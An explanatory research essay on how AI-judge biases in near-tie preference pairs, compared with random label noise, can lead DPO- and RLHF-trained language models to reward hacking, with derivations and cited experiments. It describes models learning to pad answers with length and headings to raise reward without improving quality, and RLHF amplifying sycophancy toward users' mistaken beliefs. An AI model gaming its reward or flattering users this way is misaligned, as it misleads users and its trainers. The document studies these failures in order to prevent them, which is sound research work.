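# AI judge biases on near-tie preference pairs as a route to reward hacking

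## What does it mean for a judge's bias to decide a preference label?

Developers usually finish training a language model with preference learning. By that stage the model already writes fluently and follows instructions, and preference learning shifts which of its possible answers it tends to give. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. Because human labeling is slow and costs money, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the main hazard of this replacement, which is that the judge's labels can differ from human preferences in a consistent direction.

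That hazard looks worst in near-ties, where the two answers are about equally good. A near-tie has no right label by the trainer's intended standard, but a pipeline may store one anyway. If the judge decides near-ties by length or formatting, the labels record that bias, and training on many of them may make the model wordier without making it better. How much this matters depends on how training turns labels into changes in the model.

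### One prompt, two answers, one label

Suppose a user asks how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting. The model samples two answers, drawing each next word at random from its own probabilities, so the same prompt gives different text each time. Answer A is fifty words of advice: dry the pan on a warm stove, rub in a thin film of oil, and never leave it to soak. Answer B gives the same advice in a hundred and fifty words, with headings and a closing summary. The developer's script sends the prompt and both answers to the judge, which returns "B". The dataset gains a row containing the prompt, B as the chosen answer, and A as the rejected one. Later the training algorithm uses that row to adjust the model's weights so that B becomes slightly more likely and A slightly less likely.

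*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, gathers four answers per prompt from a pool of models and adds answers from the model in training. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The pipeline averages the four ratings, labels the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picks the rejected answer at random from those with a lower average. If the ratings are whole numbers, one extra point on one aspect raises the average by a quarter of a point, which is enough to win. The stored row looks the same as one with a margin of three points.

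### From labels to scores

To learn from such rows, a trainer needs some assumption about how quality and labels hang together. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. It gives every answer a score $r$ and sets the chance that A beats B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

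The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate scores from results. If one sort of answer wins 80% of its comparisons with another sort, the best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, whether the wins come from better advice or from headings.

A reward model is a neural network that does this for answers in general. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe: start from the language model itself, add a layer that produces a single number, and adjust the weights $\phi$ to make

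$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

as small as possible on average, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the pan example, this pushes B's score above A's. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, and computes each answer's score from the language model's own probabilities:

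$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after the prompt; $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near that copy. The score $\hat r$ is the implicit reward: it measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The DPO loss is the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of

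$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big),$$

which is the reward-model loss over again, with the implicit reward in the place of $r_\phi$.

The loss has no term for the quality gap, the true difference in quality between the two answers. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger when the implicit rewards are in the wrong order. At the first step both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, so the pan pair starts with the same weight as a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong. The weight also falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, doubling B's probability and halving A's only lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.47.

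A near-tie becomes a problem when a judge turns it into a win for one answer, rather than leaving it a tie. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, the developers score a group of answers to each prompt and drop any group whose scores are all identical, because it gives no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the weights.

### Repeated rounds

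Developers often repeat the cycle and let the model write the answers for its own next round. A pair in which both answers come from the model in training is an on-policy pair. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also made the model its own judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples to produce a model called M1. For each new prompt, M1 wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged each answer's scores and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, unless their scores were equal. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. They repeated the cycle with M2, and DPO on 6,942 new pairs produced M3. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%.

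The rule about equal scores removes fewer near-ties than one might expect. Four equally good answers will seldom get identical averages, since the scores vary from run to run and reflect the judge's biases, so there is nearly always a highest and a lowest. Other pipelines shorten the cycle to a single training step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two answers at every step, an AI judge picks one, and the DPO update follows immediately. A bias the model learns in one round affects the answers the judge compares in the next.

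### Three kinds of close pair

People call a pair "close" when its two responses are equal in quality, when the judge cannot tell them apart, or when they are equal on only one criterion. A wrong label has different consequences in each case.

The pan answers are equal in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, came near to this case with 29 pairs of evenly matched answers. Two OpenAI models compared each pair 50 times and also scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, yet in direct comparison both judges went on naming winners. On average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, which means that most verdicts were repeatable. On a true near-tie that is no comfort, since something steady must be settling the matter and it isn't quality.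 (Most of the scores sat above nine out of ten, though, so the scale may have hidden some real differences.)

A judge can also give nearly equal scores to a pair that differs in quality. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and compares an automated judge with people. When a person had a clear preference, the judge agreed in 46.7% of the 306 cases where its scores were less than two points apart, and in 87.0% of the 1,258 cases where they were at least ten points apart. Some of the close cases were probably real ties, since two annotators who saw the same pair agreed only 59.1% of the time, but in the rest the label could be wrong rather than just arbitrary.

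Two answers tie on a single criterion much more often than they tie overall. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, asked annotators to compare 2,205 pairs in seven languages. They declared a tie on safety in 94.6% of judgments, on truthfulness in 72.4%, on relevance in 42.7% and on naturalness in 38.4%, but on overall quality in only 13.8%. In about one pair in ten, one answer won on one criterion and the other answer won on another. For a trainer who cares only about truthfulness, most of these pairs are ties, and a judge that picks an overall winner will label them on other grounds, even if every reader agrees with the verdict. The tie rates also depend heavily on the annotators. Ties on naturalness ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French.

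### Noise, bias and reward hacking

Random label noise consists of wrong or arbitrary labels that are unrelated to any feature of the answers. For example, a software fault might swap the two answers in one row out of ten, whatever the answers contain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual model, in which each label flips with probability $\epsilon$, typically between 0.05 and 0.2. These errors mostly cancel out in a large dataset.

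Systematic judge bias is a consistent preference for a feature that the intended standard does not reward. Suppose the judge compares a thousand pairs like the two pan answers and picks the one with headings 800 times. In the notation of Xia and colleagues, $g$ is the probability that a human prefers the first answer and $\tilde g$ is the probability that the judge does. When the first answer is the one with headings, $g$ would be 0.5 here and $\tilde g$ would be 0.8, and the error consistently favors the answer with headings.

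However, human labels are an imperfect standard for this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which an annotator model following a rule to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers. A judge may also be meant to reward a feature to some degree. Yuan and colleagues' judging prompt gives credit for a well-organised answer, so with that prompt a preference for headings is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what good organisation deserves.

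*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict definition, in which the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down. In its example, an owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as the true reward falling below that of the policy training began with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that the failure rarely looks like collapse in language models, which instead learn to look good under evaluation. In a looser sense that fits this observation, reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does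 not. A model that adds headings and a closing summary to every answer without changing the advice is hacking its reward in this looser sense, but it meets the strict definitions only if the padding makes the answers worse.

Under the strict definition from Skalse and colleagues, two rewards conflict only if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. A judge that used length only to break exact ties, and never let it outweigh a real difference, would not conflict with the true reward. The bias becomes harmful when it also affects pairs that aren't tied. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so if headings are worth 1.39 on tied pairs and the model applies that bonus everywhere, an answer with headings will outrank a plain one that is better by 1.

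### The claim as a chain of five links

The claim that near-ties are a route to reward hacking can now be put as five steps, each of which can fail.

1. The model's answers to a prompt become similar in quality. This fails if sampling stays varied, or if developers build a contrast in: for one of its datasets, *Olmo 3* takes answers from models chosen to create a gap in reasoning quality.
2. The judge still names a winner. This fails if the pipeline accepts ties and drops them. *ReFigBench*, for instance, treats any margin under two points as a tie.
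3. Surface features, those that can change while the substance stays the same, settle the choice. This fails if the verdict is close to a coin flip, or turns on a small difference that the trainer does value.
4. Training picks those features up. This fails if near-ties are few, or if clear pairs in the same dataset teach the opposite.
5. The model exploits the features without improving. This fails if the penalty for drifting keeps the change small, or if quality rises along with length.

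The effects of the first three links multiply. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of pairs were near-ties and a surface feature decided 60% of those, it would decide 18% of all labels. The fourth link concerns whether 18% is enough to change a model.

Researchers have mostly tested the links between judge bias and reward hacking separately. Yagubyan and Mikhailov and colleagues studied judges' verdicts but didn't train a model on them. Yuan and colleagues trained a model over several rounds, but they chose preference pairs using the judge's own scores, which can't show how many pairs were actually near-ties.

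A reassuring result about ranking existing texts may not carry over to training a model. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that errors on close pairs do little harm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a flipped verdict changes the fit by the size of the score difference, which is nearly zero for a close pair. They had six models rank school texts and student essays, and found that a judge's consistency on far-apart pairs closely tracked the accuracy of its ranking (a correlation of 0.90), while its consistency on close pairs hardly did (0.25, not statistically significant). By their reasoning, a judge that gets far-apart pairs right but decides close ones by length is much better than one that does the reverse. This seems right for ranking existing texts, whose length doesn't depend on the judge's preferences, but a model in training can change the length of what it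 writes to match them.

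## Why would random errors cancel and a shared preference not?

Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs do little harm depends on giving each text a single score, but a model can learn more than one thing from a label. If two answers are nearly equal in quality but far apart in length, a label on that pair changes what the model learns about length by the full difference in length. Over a whole dataset, these changes cancel if the labels are unrelated to length and add up if the labels tend to favor longer or shorter answers.

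### A judge with two coefficients

Give every answer a quality $q$, on the trainer's intended standard, and an amount $z$ of some surface feature, say length. For answers A and B, let $\Delta q$ and $\Delta z$ be A's lead in each. Suppose the judge picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta z).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score $aq + bz$. The coefficient $a$ measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and $b$ is its systematic bias. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, an answer one unit better than another of the same length wins 88% of the time, and an answer one unit longer than another of the same quality wins 62% of the time.

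To keep the training side equally simple, let DPO change only two weights in the model, $w_q$ for quality and $w_z$ for length, so that A's lead in implicit reward is $\beta(w_q\,\Delta q + w_z\,\Delta z)$. Both weights start at zero, so every pair counts equally in the first update, and a single pair changes $(w_q, w_z)$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,s\,(\Delta q,\ \Delta z),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the judge picked A and $-1$ if it picked B. The label enters only through this sign. Picking the longer answer raises $w_z$, and picking the shorter one would have lowered it by exactly as much.

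### Random flips shorten the update without turning it

Now let random label noise flip each label with probability $\epsilon$. The sign $s$ survives with probability $1-\epsilon$ and reverses with probability $\epsilon$, so its average is $(1-\epsilon) - \epsilon = 1 - 2\epsilon$ times what it was. That factor is the same for every pair, which gives

$$E[\text{update with flips}] = (1-2\epsilon)\;E[\text{update without flips}].$$

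With a fifth of the labels flipped, the expected update is 60% as long and points in the same direction, so the model learns quality and length in the same proportion as before, only more slowly. Flips shrink the average update but not the scatter of single-pair updates around it, so the trainer needs about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many pairs to estimate the direction equally well. When half the labels are flipped ($\epsilon = 0.5$), the expected update is zero. This scaling is exact only for the first update, and checking whether the pattern holds over a full training run requires experiments with deliberately flipped labels.

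Among 1,000 pairs in which the two answers are equally good and one is 1.6 units longer, coin flips would favour the longer answer about 500 times, give or take 16. The biased judge with $b = 0.5$ picks the longer answer with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, which is about 690 times. With 100,000 pairs, the typical imbalance from coin flips shrinks from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16, while the judge's excess stays at 19 points. Random labels never cancel exactly, but the remaining imbalance becomes negligible compared with everything else in the dataset.

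### How the mix of pairs changes the lesson

Suppose next that $\Delta q$ and $\Delta z$ vary independently from pair to pair, each with a normal distribution around zero. The expected first update is then proportional to

$$\big(a\,\mathrm{Var}\,\Delta q,\ \ b\,\mathrm{Var}\,\Delta z\big).$$

Let $u = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta z$. For a given pair, the average of $s$ is $2\sigma(u) - 1$. By Stein's lemma, if $X$ is normal with mean zero, the average of $X\,g(X)$ equals the variance of $X$ times the average slope of $g$. The derivative of $2\sigma(u) - 1$ is $2a\,\sigma'(u)$ with respect to $\Delta q$ and $2b\,\sigma'(u)$ with respect to $\Delta z$, so the two differ only in the factors $a$ and $b$.

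The table applies this to the judge with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ when $\Delta z$ has a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a noise-free version of the judge, which always picks the answer with the higher $aq + bz$, so none of its errors are random.

| Standard deviation of $\Delta q$ | Quality to length in the first update | Noise-free labels that contradict quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 : 1 | 7.8% |
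| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 14.8% |
| 0.2 | 1 : 6.25 | 28.5% |

The percentages come from the formula

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{b\;\mathrm{SD}\,\Delta z}{a\;\mathrm{SD}\,\Delta q}\right).$$

They rise much more slowly than the ratio in the middle column shifts, because the ratio depends on the square of the typical quality gap. In the middle row, the judge still picks the better answer in 85% of pairs, which would look respectable in an accuracy test, but the first update already pushes toward length as strongly as toward quality.

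The tipping reflects a stronger push towards length as well as a weaker push towards quality. For the original judge, which picks by probability, the push towards quality falls by about 94% between the top and bottom rows, and the push towards length grows by about half. Where quality gaps are large, they decide most comparisons, so length rarely affects the result.

### Which errors count as shared

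To cancel, errors must be independent of each other and average out to zero for any given kind of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) separates these two conditions. It presents a hypothesis, with illustrative numbers, not measurements, about human raters whose judgment may shift under prolonged exposure to distressing material. If the shifts are independent and average zero, they behave like extra noise. If a fraction $f$ of the labels shifts in one direction by $\delta$, the overall preference moves by $f\delta$, even when no rater influences another. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%.

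Correlation between raters makes those three points harder to measure without changing them, since labels that rise and fall together carry less information than independent ones. In one of their examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

A preference three points above even (53% to 47%) amounts to a score gap of only $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$ in a Bradley–Terry reward model. But if training reaches the ideal solution, a language model that maximises reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is a factor of 3.3 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

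When one AI judge labels a whole dataset, every label shares its tastes. A panel of different judges would help only in part. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, worked out which part, with human annotators in mind. They give annotator $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ towards some attribute of the answers and split it into two pieces:

$$\theta_k = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the group's average bias and $\varepsilon_k$ is the annotator's personal deviation from it. During training, the model's input includes the prompt and answer but not the annotator's identity. The model can therefore fit $\bar\theta$ by making the attribute more likely, but it cannot fit the $\varepsilon_k$, because a single set of answer probabilities cannot favour headings for one annotator and avoid them for another. By the same reasoning, a panel of AI judges would average away each judge's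 individual biases but pass on any shared preference for length.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this by adding signatures to existing answers and having sixty simulated annotators vote on them. The annotators favoured names typical of women by about 1.0 in log-odds on average, though individuals varied widely. After DPO, a model with half a billion parameters signed with such names 96% of the time, up from 50%. For names typical of Black Americans, a third of the annotators leaned the other way, which lowered the average bias, but the model still went from 52% to 99%.

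They also proved that nobody can tell from the votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If every annotator's bias goes up by some amount and the attribute's real worth goes down by the same amount, the probability of every vote stays the same. In the judge model above, a trainer can learn $b$ from the labels, but somebody has to decide from outside the data whether length is really worth that much.

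### The correct-model objection

So far close pairs look like the culprit, since the first update tips towards length as they take over the dataset. But training doesn't end with the first update. As the weights grow, pairs that the model already ranks correctly lose influence. With enough data and enough training, the fit settles at

$$\beta w_q = a, \qquad \beta w_z = b,$$

whatever the mix of close and clear pairs. In effect, the later updates divide each part of the first one by its own variance, and the dependence on the mix drops out.

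This works because the bias is present in the clear pairs too. When A is one unit better, the judge picks it 92% of the time if it is also one unit longer, and 82% of the time if it is one unit shorter. The log-odds are 2.5 and 1.5, a difference of 1. On exact ties, the judge picks A 62% and 38% of the time for the same two length differences. The log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, also a difference of 1. Both sets of pairs give $b = 0.5$, but the ties need about half as many labels because no difference in quality obscures the effect of length.

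*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general version of this for a large class of problems that includes logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression. If the model has the correct form, fitting it by maximum likelihood on one population of inputs also finds the best predictor for another population. On this view, close pairs do not create the bias, and a trainer who discarded them all would still get the same $b$.

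We think this is the most serious objection to blaming close pairs, but it holds only if training continues long enough to reach the end point and the Bradley–Terry formula describes the judge correctly.

### Why more data does not remove the reliance

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the end point of DPO for the harder case in which quality and surface features are correlated, as they are when better answers also tend to be longer. They assume that differences in implicit reward stay small throughout training. With one quality feature and one surface feature, their solution for the weight on length comes down to

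$$w_z = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V_q\,m_z - C\,m_q}{V_q V_z - C^2}.$$

Here $m_q$ and $m_z$ are the average differences in quality and length between the chosen and rejected answers (chosen minus rejected), $V_q$ and $V_z$ are the average squared differences, and $C$ is the average product of the two differences. The part with $m_z$ is the mean term. Chosen answers are longer on average, so the model learns to favour length. The part with $C$ is the leakage term, which comes from the correlation between length and quality.

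Suppose $V_q = V_z = 1$, $C = 0.5$ and $m_q = 0.4$. Chosen answers should then be 0.2 units longer than rejected ones simply because they are better. If they are 0.2 units longer, the mean term and the leakage term cancel, and the model learns no preference about length. If they are 0.3 units longer, it learns to favour length. If a developer has balanced the dataset so that chosen and rejected answers are equally long, the model learns to avoid length, because nothing offsets the leakage term. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which describes a method for cancelling the mean term, acknowledges that leakage remains whenever facts and style are correlated across pairs.

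The quantities in the formula don't depend on the size of the dataset, so more pairs from the same source only make our estimates of them more precise. Moya and colleagues therefore split the loss after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and a remainder, which doesn't. The remainder does harm only when the link between surface features and quality changes between training and use.

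When that link was reversed at test time, the accuracy of a small neural network trained on artificial data stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. In the same study, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained to choose between hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the street number tracked the hotel's true value almost perfectly. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the link held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. The correlation in training was 0.99, though, and length is surely a much weaker guide to quality in ordinary preference data.

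A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, goes further and argues that the reliance remains even if the labels match true quality perfectly. That is too strong as a general rule, because the researchers' theorem allows exceptions in which the mean and leakage terms cancel exactly. A Bradley–Terry judge that responds only to quality is one such exception. While scores are small, this judge gives $m_q = aV_q/2$ and $m_z = aC/2$, so the numerator is zero. Adding the bias $b$ back in gives $w_z = b/\beta$. For the judge in this argument, the persistence result and the correct-model objection therefore lead to the same conclusion, that unlimited data leaves a reliance of exactly $b$. An unbiased judge can still produce some reliance, but only if its choices depart from the Bradley–Terry formula or the model cannot represent quality well.

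A real training run that stops well short of the end point could keep some of the tilt towards surface features from its first updates, and that tilt depends on how many pairs were close. In one of their simulations, a Bradley–Terry judge labelled pairs on quality alone, so the weight on surface features should have ended up near zero. It overshot the predicted value, then drifted down, and was still too high after 15,000 steps.

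### What optimisation does with a biased reward

Even a perfectly fitted reward model can cause trouble when answers are close. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied what happens when a language model maximises a fixed reward with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Under light optimisation, the average of any feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured among the answers that the starting model would give to the same prompt. With the reward $aq + bz$ and no correlation between quality and length among those answers, the changes are

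$$\frac{a\,\mathrm{Var}\,q}{\beta} \quad\text{in quality and}\quad \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}\,z}{\beta} \quad\text{in length},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

These proportions match those in the table because the difference between two independent answers has twice the variance of a single answer, in both quality and length. If the model's answers to a prompt hardly differ in quality but vary widely in length, optimisation has little variation in quality to select on and much more in length. Optimising against a reward model that learned $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ entirely from clear pairs would still change quality and length in a ratio of about 1 to 6.

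Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers to each prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

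Variance may also explain an odd result from Ferrara and colleagues. Human annotators in one dataset favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens, but raised its Markdown rate only from 58% to 62%, a change within measurement uncertainty. If the prompt largely determines whether an answer has formatting, then answers to the same prompt differ little in formatting, and optimisation has little variation to act on. Ferrara and colleagues did not test this explanation.

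This reply to the objection requires a biased reward and a model whose answers are similar in quality, but it doesn't require any labels on close pairs. The bias could have come from clear pairs, or from a judge that scores answers one at a time. So while the reply is a good reason to worry about $b$, it gives no reason to think that removing close pairs from the training data would lower $b$.

### When the share of close pairs does matter

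The objection's other condition is that one value of $b$ describes the judge on every pair. The judge that uses length only to break ties picks a clearly better answer 88% of the time, regardless of length. When the two answers are equally good, it picks the longer one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. No single $b$ fits both cases, so a reward model with one weight for length has to settle on a compromise that depends on the share of ties. Suppose the longer answer is always one unit longer and, in the clear pairs, is equally likely to be better or worse. If half of the pairs are ties, the fitted weight on length is about 0.69. If one pair in ten is a tie, it is about 0.2, and with no ties it is zero, so in this case the close pairs do create the bias.

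Clear pairs can also push the other way. Shapira and colleagues showed that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average reward gap between answers with and without a feature has the same sign as the average log-odds that the answer with the feature wins. Narrow wins add little to that average. Suppose answers with headings win 60% of the time in nine of ten comparisons and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the headings accompany a serious mistake. The nine narrow wins add 3.6 in log-odds and the one large loss subtracts 4.6, so answers with headings get a slightly lower reward on average even though they are favoured in most comparisons.

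Whether close pairs add bias of their own therefore depends on how real judges weigh length. If length adds the same amount to the log-odds on every pair, the bias is easier to see on close pairs, but a reward model would learn it from the clear pairs anyway. If length adds more when the answers are nearly equal, the labels on close pairs introduce additional bias.

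## Does random label noise average out in practice?

The $1-2\epsilon$ result for random flips is exact only for the first update. Researchers test the effect of flips over a whole training run by taking an ordinary preference dataset, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, and training on the result. The damage is usually modest when fewer than about 30% of labels are flipped and grows quickly above 40%.

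### Reward models trained on flipped pairs

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. They report that performance hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

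Those percentages make the results look slightly better than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would score 71% of that. The worst combination, Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), retained 79% of its best accuracy, which would be an accuracy of 55% under the same assumption.

As the flip rate $\epsilon$ rose, the models' predictions became less confident, but their rankings mostly didn't reverse. A Bradley–Terry fit should behave this way. If the better answer wins with probability $p$ under clean labels, it wins with probability $(1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p)$ under noisy ones, which is on the same side of 50% as $p$ as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.5.

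Random label flips weaken strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones, though. With 30% of labels flipped, a 95% preference becomes 68% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. In log-odds, the strong preference falls to about 25% of its original size and the weak one to about 40%. So by the end of training, random flips can dilute a clear preference for correct answers more than a slight preference for long ones, and an accuracy score wouldn't show this.

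Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested heavier noise using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people grade each pair of answers on seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). They replaced a share of the grades with random ones, trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners.

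| Grades replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy | Share of the clean model's lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 65% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 9% |

A random grade favours the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so replacing 75% of grades with random ones does roughly as much damage as flipping 37.5% of labels. After this conversion, the two studies agree fairly well. The individual figures are rough, however, since accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions was higher with three quarters of the grades replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%).

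In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades one level up or down. They call this "systematic shift noise", but the direction of each move was random and unrelated to the answers. A pair graded as about equal became a narrow win for one side or the other. When they moved every grade, accuracy was 84.6%, no worse than with clean grades. This is close to a judge settling near-ties by coin flip, although the reward model was learning from graded labels rather than plain wins.

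### Win rates after preference training

Language models trained on noisy labels show a clearer threshold. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports win rates on two tasks. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the trained models still won more than half of their comparisons, but at 50% they won fewer than half, so training on random labels was worse than no training.

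The amount of data needed to offset the noise rises similarly. By the $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ rule, a trainer needs about 6 times as many pairs as with clean labels at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. A dataset of fixed size is therefore much more likely to be large enough at 30% than at 45%.

Gao and colleagues also compared three types of noise and found no significant difference between them at equal rates. They concluded that the rate of noise mattered but the type did not. If that held for every kind of error, a biased judge would be no worse than a careless one that made as many mistakes. Their result is direct evidence for treating all label errors with equal care, but only for the three types they tested.

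*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) repeated the flip test with newer models and GPT-5 as the evaluator. After DPO on HH, Llama-3.2-3B beat its pre-DPO version in 85.4% of comparisons with no added flips, 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%.

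At the highest rate of label flipping, 40%, using a reward model to choose answers could give worse results than not choosing at all. Wang and colleagues had a model write twenty answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. With Qwen-3-1.7B on HH, the picks beat the model's ordinary output 63.4% of the time without added flips, but only 43.9% of the time with 40% of labels flipped.

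The zero-noise baseline in these experiments still includes the errors in the original labels. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of pairs in real datasets are noisy. If 20% of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping a random 20% of all labels would leave $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ of the signal, equivalent to a total flip rate of 32%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If flips are random and the trainer knows their rate, a change to the loss can cancel their average effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss $L$ with

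$$\hat L_\epsilon(y_w, y_l) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Here $L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary loss for the pair as labelled, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. When we average over correct and wrong labels, the wrong-label terms cancel and the coefficients of the correct-label terms sum to $\big((1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2\big)/(1-2\epsilon) = 1$, which leaves the clean loss.

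They tested this robust DPO on film reviews. GPT-2 large continued the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true score, which was close to 1 for positive reviews. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded near-ties, and then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, while robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

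In that test the researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it. For real data they recommend tuning it, and on HH they got the best results with 0.1 after trying rates from 0.1 to 0.4. Wang and colleagues object that a precise estimate isn't feasible in practice. But in their own comparison, with tuned settings and 40% of HH labels flipped, robust DPO had a win rate of 84.4%, compared with 69.8% for DPO.

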